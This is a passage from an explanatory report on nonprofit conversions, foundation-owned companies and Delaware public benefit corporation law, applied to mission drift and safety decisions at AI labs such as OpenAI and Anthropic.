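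By one estimate, converting hospitals from nonprofit to for-profit reduced emergency room spending, Medicaid patients' days in the hospital, and social work services. Converted hospitals added intensive care beds for surgery patients, who are profitable, and had fewer intensive care beds of other kinds. Emergency visits rose at nearby nonprofit hospitals, probably because patients went there instead. The converted hospitals' total profits did not clearly increase, because they lost tax breaks, donations and grants.

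The direction of these effects is more believable than their size. An increase of one standard deviation in the likelihood of being for-profit reduced emergency room spending by an estimated $55,000 per bed, more than the average of about $40,000. A full conversion is a change of at least two standard deviations, which would imply a cut of $110,000 or more. The paper's explanation is that the estimate reflects hospitals in severe financial trouble. That might explain a large effect, but hardly one almost three times average spending.

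| Study | Hospitals that became for-profit | Deaths | Care that loses money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picone and colleagues | 133, in 1984–1995 | Higher for about two years | Not studied |
| *Changes in Hospital Performance after Ownership Conversions* | Conversions in 1987–1998 | Not studied | No reduction |
| Joynt, Orav and Jha | 237, in the 2000s | No change | No change in the proportion of Medicaid patients |
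| Herpfer and colleagues | 509, in 1991–2019 | No link to local death rates | Less emergency and Medicaid care |

*Changes in Hospital Performance after Ownership Conversions* found that converted hospitals cut staff more than others did but provided as much unprofitable care as before. This does not fit the expectation that profit-seeking owners will drop poor patients. The results on Medicaid may conflict less than they seem to, because a hospital that treats fewer patients of every kind will have fewer Medicaid patient days but the same Medicaid share of admissions.

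Some studies also count government hospitals as nonprofits. In the study by Herpfer and colleagues, about a quarter of the hospitals that converted had been public. *The Impact of Privatization* (Duggan, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 258 privatizations of public hospitals led to about 920 additional deaths a year and saved local governments $694 million a year. Privatizing a public hospital may therefore be more dangerous than converting a private nonprofit, and a study that combines the two could attribute harm from privatization to the loss of nonprofit status.

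Nonprofit hospitals lost 15 percent of their share of their region's Medicaid births after private equity firms bought them, while hospitals that were already for-profit lost 6 percent after such purchases, according to *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health*. This fits the idea that nonprofits have more unprofitable work to give up.

Conversion probably leads hospitals to employ fewer people and, at least in some cases, to do less work that loses money. The evidence on deaths is too mixed for a firm conclusion.

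### Drift without a change of form

A hospital can also drift while remaining a nonprofit. Cutler and Horwitz found that for-profit hospitals increased their income by exploiting loopholes in Medicare's payment rules, and that nearby nonprofits copied them within a few years. A later comparison of the two groups would have shown little difference, although the nonprofits had changed.

Nonprofit boards also tend to reward financial results. Lewellen and colleagues found that chief executives' pay at nonprofit hospitals rose with profits but was unrelated to the quality of care or the amount of charity. Boards may do this because profit is easier to measure, but it gives executives little personal reason to protect expensive services for the poor.

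Evidence from hospital systems supports part of the case for investor control. The boards of large nonprofit systems averaged 19.8 members, compared with 9.0 at for-profit systems, and few of the nonprofits' independent directors had worked in hospitals. A typical outside director of a for-profit system earned about $270,000 a year and held $594,000 in its stock, while nonprofit directors usually received nothing.

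Takeovers also put less pressure on nonprofit hospitals. Another hospital system can gain control of a nonprofit's board, and chief executives left much more often after such deals. Hospital systems acquired 4.8 percent of for-profit hospitals each year, about 2 percentage points more than the rate for similar nonprofits. Poor finances made a nonprofit more likely to be acquired, but poor care or a lack of charity did not.

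State supervision explains more than half of that gap. A nonprofit hospital's chance of being acquired in a given year was 1.1 percentage points lower than a for-profit's in states that required no special approval to acquire a nonprofit, and 3.7 points lower in states that required one approval. The laws seem to discourage buyers whether or not a hospital is doing well, and financially weak nonprofits were more likely to close in the stricter states. A rule meant to protect a charity's mission can therefore also protect bad managers, which sometimes leads to the hospital closing.

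Even so, the nonprofit hospitals had better average scores on an index of deaths, readmissions and patients' recommendations. Other differences between the hospitals may explain this, but the better scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that weak monitoring of managers necessarily leads to worse results for the people a nonprofit serves.

Herpfer and colleagues suggest that the tax code partly fills the role that stockholders have elsewhere. To keep its federal tax exemption, a nonprofit hospital is expected, among other things, to run an emergency room open to everyone, accept Medicaid patients and draw its board from the community. After converting, hospitals cut services that they had needed to provide for the exemption. Directors who cared about poor patients might have kept those services anyway, so the pattern doesn't prove that taxes were the reason. After conversion, boards also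 became more likely to include someone with a business or law degree and less likely to include a doctor.

### Health insurers that left the nonprofit form

When several nonprofit Blue Cross insurers became for-profit companies in the 1990s, regulators had to decide how much of the insurers' value would remain dedicated to charity.

Blue Cross of California moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks, and sold about a fifth of the subsidiary to the public in 1993. At first it planned no large charitable payment, arguing that it had not converted because the parent was still a nonprofit. The state's Department of Corporations, which regulated health plans, later demanded that the public receive the value of the charitable assets. When the company completed its conversion in 1996, more than $3.2 billion went to two new foundations, the California Endowment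 and the California HealthCare Foundation.

The legal restriction on charitable assets preserved the money, but only because a regulator insisted on it. It did not keep the insurer nonprofit. The foundations could pay for clinics and research, while WellPoint would set premiums and decide which claims to pay as a business partly owned by investors. The outcome counts as a success if drift is measured by charitable spending, but policyholders who valued having a nonprofit insurer lost it.

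### Companies owned by foundations

In Denmark, foundations control some of the largest companies, including Carlsberg and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. The foundations' boards generally do not answer to outside investors, but research by Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen suggests that this does not lead to the waste the accountability argument would predict. They found in 2021 that Danish companies owned by foundations performed better when the foundation kept more distance from the business, for instance by sharing few board members with the company. They suggest that a more distant foundation board can judge managers much as an outside owner would. The finding is a correlation, and well-run companies may find it easier to keep the two boards separate.

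A charitable trust that supports a school for needy children controls the Hershey Company, the chocolate maker. In July 2002, when more than half of the trust's money was in Hershey stock, its trustees announced plans to sell their controlling stake and diversify. The share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30 (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008, *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*).

Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, opposed the sale because it would hurt the local community. He told the court that "the public is the ultimate beneficiary of all charitable trusts," as quoted in Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey’s Trust*. After he won a preliminary injunction, the trustees dropped the sale and the shares fell to $65.

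Klick and Sitkoff compared Hershey's share price with the price predicted from movements in the wider market. The announcement of the sale produced an extra gain of more than 25 percent, and its cancellation an extra loss of nearly 12 percent. They estimate that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion in stockholders' wealth. According to Harvard Law School's *When Sweet Charity Became Bittersweet*, they also conclude that blocking it left in place about $850 million in agency costs at the trust.

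These estimates are reasonable measures of what investors expected from a sale, but they don't capture all of its costs and benefits. If a buyer had planned to close local factories, the share price would have reflected the savings but not the lost wages. Still, the trust existed for the school's children, not for the town's economy, so if there was mission drift in 2002, the official responsible for protecting the trust caused it.

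Fried and Reiter explain why the experience of Hershey and Novo Nordisk should not reassure investors in OpenAI. Hershey's trustees need the company's profits to run the school, so they would breach their duty if they appointed directors who sacrificed those profits for another cause. The Novo Nordisk Foundation exists to give the company a stable base and to fund medical research and other good works. It meets the first aim largely by keeping control of the company, and it funds the rest with money from the company.

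In both cases, a more profitable company helps the foundation do more good. But an AI lab's safety mission can require the lab to give up a profitable product. The Danish companies' success therefore shows that a business can do well without investors in control, but not that a foundation will restrain a business when doing so would reduce profits.

### From hospitals to AI labs

The hospital research gives little reason to trust the nonprofit form alone to prevent mission drift. If nonprofit hospitals copied their competitors' billing methods within a few years, a nonprofit lab that competes with Google for customers and researchers will face at least as much pressure to copy its competitors' release schedules.

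Nonprofit hospitals have to meet conditions that an official can check, such as keeping an emergency room open. The tax code has no similar rule for AI labs, so a lab can keep its exemption without testing a model for dangerous abilities or letting outsiders examine it. Regulators would have to write such conditions themselves, as the attorneys general did to some extent when OpenAI converted its for-profit arm in 2025.

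Drift would also be harder to detect at a lab. Researchers can count deaths at thousands of hospitals, but there are only a few leading labs, and the worst harms they could cause may happen once or never. Outsiders would have to rely on indirect signs, such as how long a lab delays risky releases, how much computing power it gives to safety research, and whether it weakens its published safety rules. These signs could conflict as much as the hospital measures do, and a lab's safety budget could grow more slowly than the danger from its models.

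Blue Cross of California's conversion to a for-profit company left billions of dollars for health care, and a foundation can use money like that to replace some of what a nonprofit insurer did. A foundation that receives the full value of an AI lab can pay for safety research elsewhere, but it cannot delay the lab's next model unless it also keeps control of the lab.

When a hospital drifts from its mission, it mainly harms its own patients and the poor people it stops treating. Drift at an AI lab could also harm people who would never have used its services, and none of the hospital studies measured how a nonprofit board treats such people.

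## How a Delaware public benefit corporation works

Delaware law requires the directors of a PBC to consider everyone the company materially affects, including people who never use its products. The state legislature created the form in 2013, and its rules are in sections 361 to 368 of the general corporation statute. A PBC follows the same law as a stock corporation on any point those sections do not cover, according to the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*. For example, its stockholders can inspect records, and directors who never looked at serious legal risks could face an oversight suit like the one against Blue Bell's directors.

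### The named benefit

A PBC's charter must state in its heading that the company is a PBC and name at least one specific public benefit in its statement of purpose. A public benefit is a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than the stockholders. It can be artistic, educational, environmental, medical or technological, among other kinds. Because reducing a negative effect is enough, a lab could name the prevention of AI accidents as its benefit.

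The law does not define "specific," so founders can write a benefit as broad as OpenAI's original goal of benefiting humanity. The state office that files charters does not judge whether a benefit is clear or worthwhile. A PBC's purpose can therefore be as hard to breach as a vague charitable one.

A PBC does not have to include "public benefit corporation" or "PBC" in its name. If it doesn't, it must tell buyers of new shares that it is a PBC, unless the offering or the company's stock is registered with federal securities regulators. Every PBC must state its status in notices of stockholder meetings and on any stock certificates.

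### Entering and leaving the form

A stock corporation becomes a PBC by adding a public benefit to its charter and stops being one by deleting it. The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 47*, which created the form, originally required holders of 90 percent of every class of stock to approve becoming a PBC, including classes that normally had no vote. Leaving the form or changing the named benefit required approval from holders of two-thirds of every class.

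Stockholders who opposed becoming a PBC could also demand an appraisal, in which the Court of Chancery decides what their shares are worth and the company pays that amount. None of these rules applied until a company had received payment for stock, so founders could choose the form freely at the start.

The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 75* (2015) changed the vote required for a corporation to become or stop being a public benefit corporation. Under the resulting rule, set out in the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019), either change needed approval from two-thirds of the voting stock, with no separate vote for each class. Most stockholders of listed companies also lost the right to an appraisal.

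The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 341* (2020) then lowered the threshold for both votes to a majority and ended the special appraisal right for stockholders of companies becoming PBCs.

| Period | Vote to become a PBC | Vote to leave the form or change the benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2013 to July 2015 | 90% of each class, voting or not | Two-thirds of each class, voting or not |
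| August 2015 to July 2020 | Two-thirds of the voting stock | Two-thirds of the voting stock |
| Since July 2020 | Majority of the voting stock | Majority of the voting stock |

Lowering the vote needed to become a PBC made the form practical for companies that already had many investors. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs whose shares trade publicly or soon will. But lowering the vote needed to stop being a PBC weakened the commitment. In 2019, founders with 35 percent of a lab's votes could have blocked its exit, while today the other stockholders could outvote them.

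The board still has to propose the amendment before stockholders can vote on it, so if the directors refuse, stockholders would have to replace them before they could take a lab out of the form. A charter can also require a larger vote than the statute does. Delaware amended its corporation law again in 2026, but the three changes described in Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) are to other sections.

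Section 363 once contained all these voting rules, but its only remaining rule is that a nonprofit nonstock corporation may not merge with a PBC. This rule probably exists to prevent mergers from transferring charitable assets to stockholders. It does not stop a nonprofit from owning stock in a PBC, as OpenAI's nonprofit does.

### The three-way balance

Section 365 requires directors to balance stockholders' returns, the named benefit and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, but it does not rank or weight these three interests.

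The two public interests can also conflict with each other. Suppose a lab whose named benefit is AI safety wants to pay for more safety research by laying off 2,000 employees. The research would serve the named benefit, but the layoffs would hurt the employees, who are materially affected. The directors must consider both, along with the effect on the share price, and may reasonably decide either way.

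Cook (2026), in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, explains that a PBC's directors, unlike an ordinary corporation's, can consider employees or the public for their own sake. They can also say so openly. The founders of Craigslist might have fared better in court with such a charter. But a PBC's directors have less freedom than a charity's, because they cannot ignore investors' returns.

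### Protection from liability

The people a PBC is supposed to help cannot sue its directors for failing to help them. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. If a lab's model helped criminals shut down a town's water supply, the town could not sue the directors for giving too little weight to its interests, though it might be able to sue the lab for damages under ordinary injury law.

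Stockholders face a different obstacle, because a director's balancing decision satisfies their duties if it is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." This safe harbor closely resembles the business judgment rule, and few decisions are unreasonable enough to fail the last requirement.

Owning the company's stock does not by itself make a PBC director "interested," unless the same holding would create a conflict at an ordinary corporation. Stock gives directors of an ordinary corporation a reason to serve the people they are supposed to serve, but it gives PBC directors a reason to favor one of the three interests over the other two. A director with $50 million in a lab's shares can vote to release a profitable but risky model and still count as disinterested.

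Under the original act, a charter could provide that directors without a conflict of interest did not act disloyally or in bad faith if they failed to balance at all. The 2020 amendments made this the rule unless the charter provides otherwise. Most charters excuse directors from paying damages for anything short of bad faith or disloyalty, so directors without a conflict will rarely owe money for neglecting the public benefit. A judge could still order them to stop or reconsider a decision that fell outside the safe harbor.

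### The report to stockholders

At least once every two years, a PBC must send its stockholders a statement on how well it has promoted its named benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must cover:

- the objectives the board has set
- the standards it uses to measure progress
- factual information about the results under those standards
- an assessment of the company's success

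The board chooses the objectives and standards, and the company assesses its own success in meeting them. A lab could set an objective of publishing 20 safety papers, publish them, and report complete success in the same year that it halved its testing time. Its statement to stockholders could leave out the reduction in testing, which they would most need to know about, and still satisfy section 366.

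Delaware law does not require the company to publish the statement or have an outsider check it, but the company's charter or bylaws may require either. At a listed company with thousands of stockholders, the statement is likely to become public anyway. At a private lab, it may go only to a few investors and employees, who may have agreed to keep the company's information confidential. The eight sections set no penalty for a late or uninformative statement.

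### Who may sue

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Under section 367, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2 percent of the outstanding shares on the day they file suit. If the company's shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is 2 percent or shares with a market value of $2 million, whichever is less.

These two thresholds are far apart for a large company. Suppose a private lab has 500 million shares worth $200 each, for a total of $100 billion. Plaintiffs need 10 million shares, worth $2 billion. If the lab lists its shares at the same price, plaintiffs need only 10,000 shares, worth $2 million. The 2 percent test matters at a listed company only when the company is worth less than $100 million.

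Anthropic's shares trade on the Nasdaq, and a $2 million holding is about 24,100 shares at the offer price of $83. That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, so the 2 percent threshold would have required about $30 billion in stock, which few investors could have held. OpenAI is still private, so its stockholders must hold 2 percent.

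The 2013 act mentioned only derivative suits, so a stockholder below the minimum shareholding could argue that they were still allowed to enforce the balancing requirement by suing directly. The 2020 amendments extended the minimum to every kind of suit over balancing, but it doesn't apply to other claims. A stockholder with nine shares of a PBC, the number Richard Tornetta had in Tesla, could still challenge a contract that enriched the chief executive at the company's expense.

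If the claim belongs to the company, a stockholder who meets the threshold must also follow the usual rules for derivative suits. The demand requirement is likely to be a serious obstacle, because it is hard to show that directors are biased when they have no conflict of interest and the law protects them from paying damages.

### The first decision on directors' duties

For 13 years, no Delaware court ruled on what duties a PBC's directors owe. The first decision came on July 29, 2026, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco. The case concerned MPower Financing, a private PBC that lends to international students in North America.

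MPower's loan agreements required it to have at least $17 million in cash by the end of January 2025, and it was running short. Two investment firms, Tilden Park and King Street, had lent it nearly $109 million and owned about a quarter of its stock. They offered $20 million more if they could also convert their existing loans into shares at $2.04 each, a price later raised to $2.25. MPower's previous financing round, in 2021, had valued the shares at $15.50. The conversion would give the two firms nearly 85 percent of the company and cut everyone else's stake from 74.5 percent to about 15 percent.

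MPower's board gave the decision to a committee of three independent directors, who hired their own lawyers and a financial adviser to look for a better deal. Stockholders with more than half the shares objected and asked for a vote, but the committee approved the financing in March 2025 without one. Eleven current and former stockholders, who together held nearly 30 percent of the shares, sued the committee and the two firms.

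The plaintiffs relied on the *Revlon* duty to seek the best price in a sale. Vice Chancellor Cook held that this duty does not bind a PBC's directors, because they cannot pursue the best price alone and also balance three interests. A judge might still examine more closely than usual whether the directors balanced those interests reasonably. Cook called this "PBC" enhanced scrutiny but did not decide whether it applies.

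For an AI lab, the clearest legal advantage of a PBC is that the board doesn't have to sell to the highest bidder. If the lab put itself up for sale and received bids of $100 billion and $95 billion, the board could take the lower bid because that bidder had a better safety record, as long as it had considered the stockholders' loss of $5 billion.

Cook dismissed the case under the safe harbor in section 365. The plaintiffs conceded that the committee had no conflict of interest, and MPower had plainly received something for its shares, so the remaining question was whether the directors had informed themselves. The plaintiffs faulted them only for not searching harder for a better price. Cook held that this was not enough because price concerned only one of the three interests the directors had to balance.

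The plaintiffs later argued that the committee had not balanced competing interests. They had not alleged this in their complaint, and they had no evidence for it because they had not first asked for the company's records. Cook therefore never decided whether the committee had considered students. The directors received the protection meant for boards that balance these interests without having to prove that they had done so.

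The safe harbor also protected the two lenders. Directors who meet its conditions have fulfilled their duties by law, so nobody can have helped them breach those duties. An ordinary charter clause that excuses directors from damages does not protect outsiders this way.

Cook wrote that plaintiffs must allege that directors failed to inform themselves about "the three interests" in the statute, but the ruling leaves unclear whether a failure on just one is enough. If plaintiffs must allege a failure on all three, a board could study its profits carefully, ignore the public and still be safe. That reading would defeat the purpose of the form, and a later judge may well reject it, but the MPower case did not require Cook to settle the question.

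The case also offers little guidance on how judges would treat a conflict between profit and mission, because both sides were arguing about money. No Delaware court has yet found that a PBC's board struck the wrong balance, and Weil describes the case law on PBC directors' duties as still scarce. The people with the strongest complaints usually cannot sue, so the lack of rulings does not show that boards have struck the right balance.

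### States that follow the model law

Many other states based their laws on a model act for "benefit corporations," promoted by the nonprofit B Lab. These laws generally require more than Delaware's. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020) lists requirements that many states impose but Delaware leaves optional, including outside evaluations, public annual reports, and special benefit directors or officers.

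The model act requires a company to have a positive effect on society and the environment as a whole, while Delaware lets the founders pick one specific benefit. Under the model act, the company must also assess itself each year against a standard written by an independent organization and publish the results, though it usually doesn't need an outside audit. To leave the form, a company needs the approval of two-thirds of each class of stock under the model act, as it originally did in Delaware.

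Outsiders have little more power to sue under the model act than under Delaware law. The model act generally limits enforcement to the company, its directors and stockholders who own at least 2 percent of its stock, and it does not allow damages for failing to create a public benefit. The director's right to sue is useful, though, because a single dissenting director at a Delaware PBC may be unable to sue.

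An annual public report would give people outside a private AI lab something to read and criticize. The outside standard is less promising because most such standards cover matters common to all businesses, such as wages, energy use and charitable giving. A lab could score well on those and still release an AI model that helps people make weapons. A useful standard for a lab would have to cover model testing and security, but the model act lets the company choose its standard.

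### The B Corp certificate

A "B Corp" is a company certified by B Lab, but many people also use the term for a PBC. Greg Brockman probably meant a PBC when he wrote in a private note about OpenAI turning into a "b-corp."

A company becomes a PBC by filing a charter with the state, which checks the paperwork and collects a fee. B Lab separately certifies companies as B Corps. They must meet its standards on matters such as working conditions and environmental impact, pay a fee and renew the certificate periodically. The certificate does not change whom the directors answer to. B Lab can withdraw it if a company stops meeting the standards, but cannot sue the directors for breaching their duties or block a decision.

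A PBC does not need B Lab's B Corp certificate. However, B Lab generally requires American companies that want the certificate to write a duty to consider groups other than shareholders into their legal structure. Companies often do this by becoming benefit corporations, which adds to the confusion between the certificate and the legal form. Ben & Jerry's became a certified B Corp in 2012, when Unilever already owned all of it. The certificate gave the company's independent directors no additional power in their later disputes with Unilever.

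### One release decision under three forms

Suppose a lab would earn $2 billion by releasing a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion in harm to outsiders. The expected harm is $5 billion. Society would be better off on average if the lab held the model back, unless the model is worth at least $3 billion to its users beyond what the lab earns.

The stockholders' calculation depends on how much of the harm the lab would have to pay for. A 1 percent chance of losing $200 billion has an expected cost of $2 billion, which would cancel the gain. So the release is profitable on average if the lab would lose less than $200 billion, or 40 percent of the harm. A loss below that amount is likely if criminals caused the harm by misusing the model, because the victims might not be able to hold the lab responsible. It is certain if the lab is worth less than $200 billion, because the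 stockholders cannot lose more than the lab is worth.

If the lab is a stock corporation, its directors may release the model for the $2 billion, or delay it if they believe a release would eventually cost stockholders more. They cannot delay it for the public's sake while admitting that the delay will make stockholders poorer. A stockholder could sue over either decision but would probably lose, unless the directors had a conflict of interest, broke the law or made such an admission.

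If the lab is a nonprofit whose purpose is safe AI for humanity, its directors may hold the model back without treating the lost revenue as important in itself. To defend a release, they could argue that the model will help its users or that the money will pay for safety research. The attorney general could challenge that argument, but nobody has a financial reason to sue over a delay.

A PBC's directors must weigh the $2 billion, the $5 billion and the named benefit together. They may delay the model and openly cite the danger to outsiders as their reason, which is the main difference from a stock corporation. They may also release it. Experts would dispute the 1 percent estimate, and the safe harbor would almost certainly protect a board that had studied it and found it too high. Even directors who accepted the estimate could argue that sensible people routinely approve risky technologies.

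A PBC's board would be most vulnerable to a lawsuit if it had considered only the revenue forecast before releasing a model. A stockholder who obtained the minutes and found no discussion of the model's danger could argue that the directors were not informed about two of the three interests. That argument would be strong if later judges require directors to inform themselves about each interest. The most likely remedy would be an order to stop the release, which would do little once customers had the model and would have no effect if anyone could download it.

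| Legal form | May the board release the model? | May it delay the model to protect outsiders? | Who could sue over a release? | Who could sue over a delay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stock corporation | Yes | Only if it expects stockholders to benefit too | Any stockholder, usually on the company's behalf | Any stockholder |
| Nonprofit corporation | Only if it serves the charitable purpose | Yes | The attorney general, and in some cases a director, member or donor | The same people, though none would gain financially |
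| PBC | Yes, after balancing | Yes, after balancing | Stockholders who meet the 2% or $2 million threshold | The same stockholders |

Whatever a lab's legal form, people injured by its model could sue the lab itself for damages, but they could not sue before the injury to make its directors fulfill their duties.

PBC stockholders have the same right to sue over a release as over a delay, but less incentive. A delay costs them $2 billion, while outsiders bear most of the risk of a release. The stockholders most likely to sue over a release are therefore those who care about more than the return on their shares. At Anthropic's offer price, an AI safety group could reach the threshold for about $2 million. But to bring a derivative suit, it would have to own shares before the board made the decision it wanted to challenge.

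## Evidence on mission drift in corporations and benefit corporations

The directors of a PBC can delay a profitable model to protect the public, but the funders, computing providers and staff they depend on may object. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review note, coined the word "superstakeholders" for these people and argues that they endanger the missions of OpenAI and Anthropic more than ordinary stockholders do.

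The phrase "amoral drift" comes from a 2017 paper on publicly traded companies by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. Suppose a lab's shares trade at $100, and a bidder who plans to cut safety testing offers $110. Someone with 100 shares would gain $1,000 by selling. They might be willing to pay $5,000 to save the testing, but if there is a one in 100,000 chance that their shares decide the outcome, refusing to sell is worth five cents to them. Most stockholders therefore sell, including many who dislike the plan.

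Directors who expect this may cut the testing themselves to raise the share price and deter bidders. Hart and Zingales add that many boards would choose profit even without a bidder, because they believe the law requires them to.

OpenAI and Anthropic were private when the note appeared, so a hostile bidder could not buy their shares on an exchange. The note focuses instead on the people who are essential to a private lab.

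### Where the pressure comes from

Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, usually pay for a year or two of work and then decide whether to pay for more. Even a firm with few votes can influence a lab's leaders, because they know they will need the firm's money again. Venture capitalists also expect most of their investments to fail and a few to make up for the losses, which gives them a reason to favor risky strategies.

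OpenAI's financing in 2025 shows how an investor can use this position. SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, had no vote on whether OpenAI restructured. But it planned to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, and the terms allowed it to reduce the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

A lab with growing sales may still depend on investors. Lévesque's report for the AI Now Institute, *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), cites Anthropic's operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. That loss is small for a company of its size, but labs also have to pay for ever larger data centers.

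A cloud company can be both a lab's investor and its main supplier. Much of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI reportedly took the form of computing credits. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would stop if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and supply it with computing power. A supplier like this can pressure a lab without holding a seat on its board, although the pressure is weaker now that both labs buy from several companies.

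Employees become superstakeholders because startups, which lack the cash to match what large companies pay, offer them stock instead. In February 2024, OpenAI arranged a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. During the crisis over Altman's dismissal the previous November, outside investors had started to pull out of such purchases and were considering valuing the shares at zero.

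Workers who receive only a salary usually prefer a stable employer to a risky one. Workers who also own stock get part of the gain if a risky strategy succeeds. AI researchers also have little to fear if it fails, because other labs would hire them quickly.

Founders' motives are harder to classify. OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit partly to avoid a duty to maximize profit, but later sought money from investors. A founder with enough votes can protect a mission from investors, but can also abandon it without effective opposition.

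*Aligned Restructuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) compares the structures of OpenAI and Anthropic with those of typical startups. Both labs did depart from the usual model. OpenAI capped its investors' profits, and Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). But OpenAI's cap was as high as 100 times the original investment. Weiss calculates that Microsoft could have made $1.3 trillion on its $13 billion at that multiple, so the cap would have mattered only if OpenAI became one of the world's largest companies. Both labs also continued to pay their staff in stock.

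Listing on a stock exchange changes the pressure on a company again. The takeover threat that Hart and Zingales describe is weak at Anthropic, because buying the publicly traded shares would not give a bidder control of the board. But a falling share price would still reduce employees' wealth and make it more expensive for the company to raise money. In *Coming Soon*, Lévesque (2026) expects the incentive to put the mission first to weaken further as labs go public.

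But a listed company has to disclose more. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed when it has to publish so little. Lévesque also sees new opportunities for stockholder activism and claims under securities law. Employees who have sold their shares on the open market can better afford to object to a decision or resign over it.

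### Is drift inevitable?

The Harvard note concludes that drift "may still be inevitable" despite the labs' efforts. Its main evidence is the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, though it describes its account of that crisis as speculative. If a breakdown in trust caused Altman's dismissal, as the later review found, the board was not clearly defending the mission against people who wanted profit. Employees and Microsoft were together able to overrule the board, but this one case doesn't show that they would do so every time the mission cost them money.

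Employees with stock have also pushed a company toward restraint. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Many of them presumably owned Google stock. Google decided not to renew the contract, and on June 7 it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The contract was tiny compared with Google's revenue, so it was easier to give up than a major product would be. But the episode shows that scarce and valuable employees do not always use their influence to increase profits.

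The prediction of mission drift is also hard to disprove, because it has no deadline. Even if a lab has kept to its mission for ten years, someone can always reply that it will drift later.

The note's proposals suggest that drift depends on how labs pay for what they need. One proposal is to give employees more stock if the lab meets its safety goals and less if it has accidents. But someone has to measure safety, and a board that had already drifted could set easy goals. The note therefore recommends an outside judge, such as the LTBT. Stock awards of this kind also typically depend on about three years of results, while some of the harm from today's research might not appear for decades.

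A lab could also borrow from people who care about its mission and use the money to pay its staff in cash. The note discusses bonds that a company does not have to repay if it meets its social goals, and cheap loans that turn into stock if the founders abandon those goals. Either kind of debt would give stockholders a reason to oppose mission drift, because they would lose money if it happened. But few lenders would accept such terms, and those who would are unlikely to have the tens of billions of dollars that a leading lab needs.

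Fan and Nguyen would instead amend corporate law to require AI startups to have a board safety committee. The requirement would not change anyone's financial interests, but it would make it harder for directors to say they had not known about a danger.

The evidence suggests that a lab that depends on a few suppliers and pays its staff in stock is likely to face strong pressure to pursue profit, whatever its charter requires. It doesn't show that mission drift is inevitable, and how often such a lab's board will give in is still unknown.

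### What studies of benefit corporations have measured

Benefit corporations are hard to count. The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* (2026) could verify public data in only 13 jurisdictions, where it found close to 7,000 benefit corporations. More than 3,000 were in Colorado, but only about 1,000 of those were in good standing as of April 2026. Delaware, probably one of the main centers for the form, publishes no complete list.

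Researchers know most about who invests in PBCs. Chen and Mezzanotti (2026), in *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*, assembled data on all Delaware PBCs and found that they raise venture capital at twice the rate of ordinary corporations. This seems to be partly because some investors care about social goals. Venture capital firms invested more in PBCs after raising funds with a social purpose, and less after states adopted policies against considering environmental and social goals in investment. Such policies can restrict the pension funds and other institutions that fund venture capital firms.

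These results weaken the idea that investors avoid PBCs. They don't show that the legal form attracts investment, since founders who choose it may differ from other founders in their ambitions, their industry or their plans to seek venture capital. They also don't show what the companies did after they raised money.

In *The Future or Fancy?*, an earlier study of early-stage investment, Dorff, Hicks and Solomon (2021) found that investors were increasingly accepting the PBC as a way to earn a reasonable return. They suspected that venture capitalists treated a company's PBC status as a secondary concern. If so, investors may have accepted the form partly because they did not expect it to cost them anything.

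Dorff and colleagues also predicted that investment in PBCs would stay concentrated in small, new companies for some time. OpenAI and Anthropic have since become very large exceptions, but they would have attracted investors under almost any legal form, so their success is not good evidence that the PBC form is popular.

The law professor J. Haskell Murray looked for the public reports that state laws required from early benefit corporations, and in 2015 he put compliance below 10 percent. Many of these companies were small and new, so the rate may be higher today and is probably higher among large companies with legal staff. The study would be hard to repeat in Delaware, where the law requires a PBC to report only to its stockholders.

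Cooley GO's *PBC Reporting*, a law firm's guide, says that a thoughtful report can lead a company to set more ambitious targets. That is plausible if the company's leaders already want to improve, but a company drifting from its mission could set easier targets.

Whether PBCs behave differently from conventional corporations is the least studied question. Hospital researchers could compare the same services at thousands of hospitals, but PBCs have chosen such different public benefits that no single measure works for a student lender, a food company and an AI lab. A good study would follow companies in one industry before and after they adopted the form. Delaware lowered the voting threshold for conversion in 2020, which could provide more cases to study by making it easier for established companies to convert.

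Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, describes two ways a listed PBC can lose its purpose. It can give up its PBC status, or it can keep that status but abandon its social goals in practice because of investor pressure. A higher voting threshold in the charter does not prevent a gradual change in conduct, which may leave no written record.

### Etsy, xAI and Google

Etsy, the online marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, became a certified B Corp in 2012 while it was an ordinary Delaware stock corporation. It went public in April 2015. To keep its certification, it would eventually have to become a public benefit corporation.

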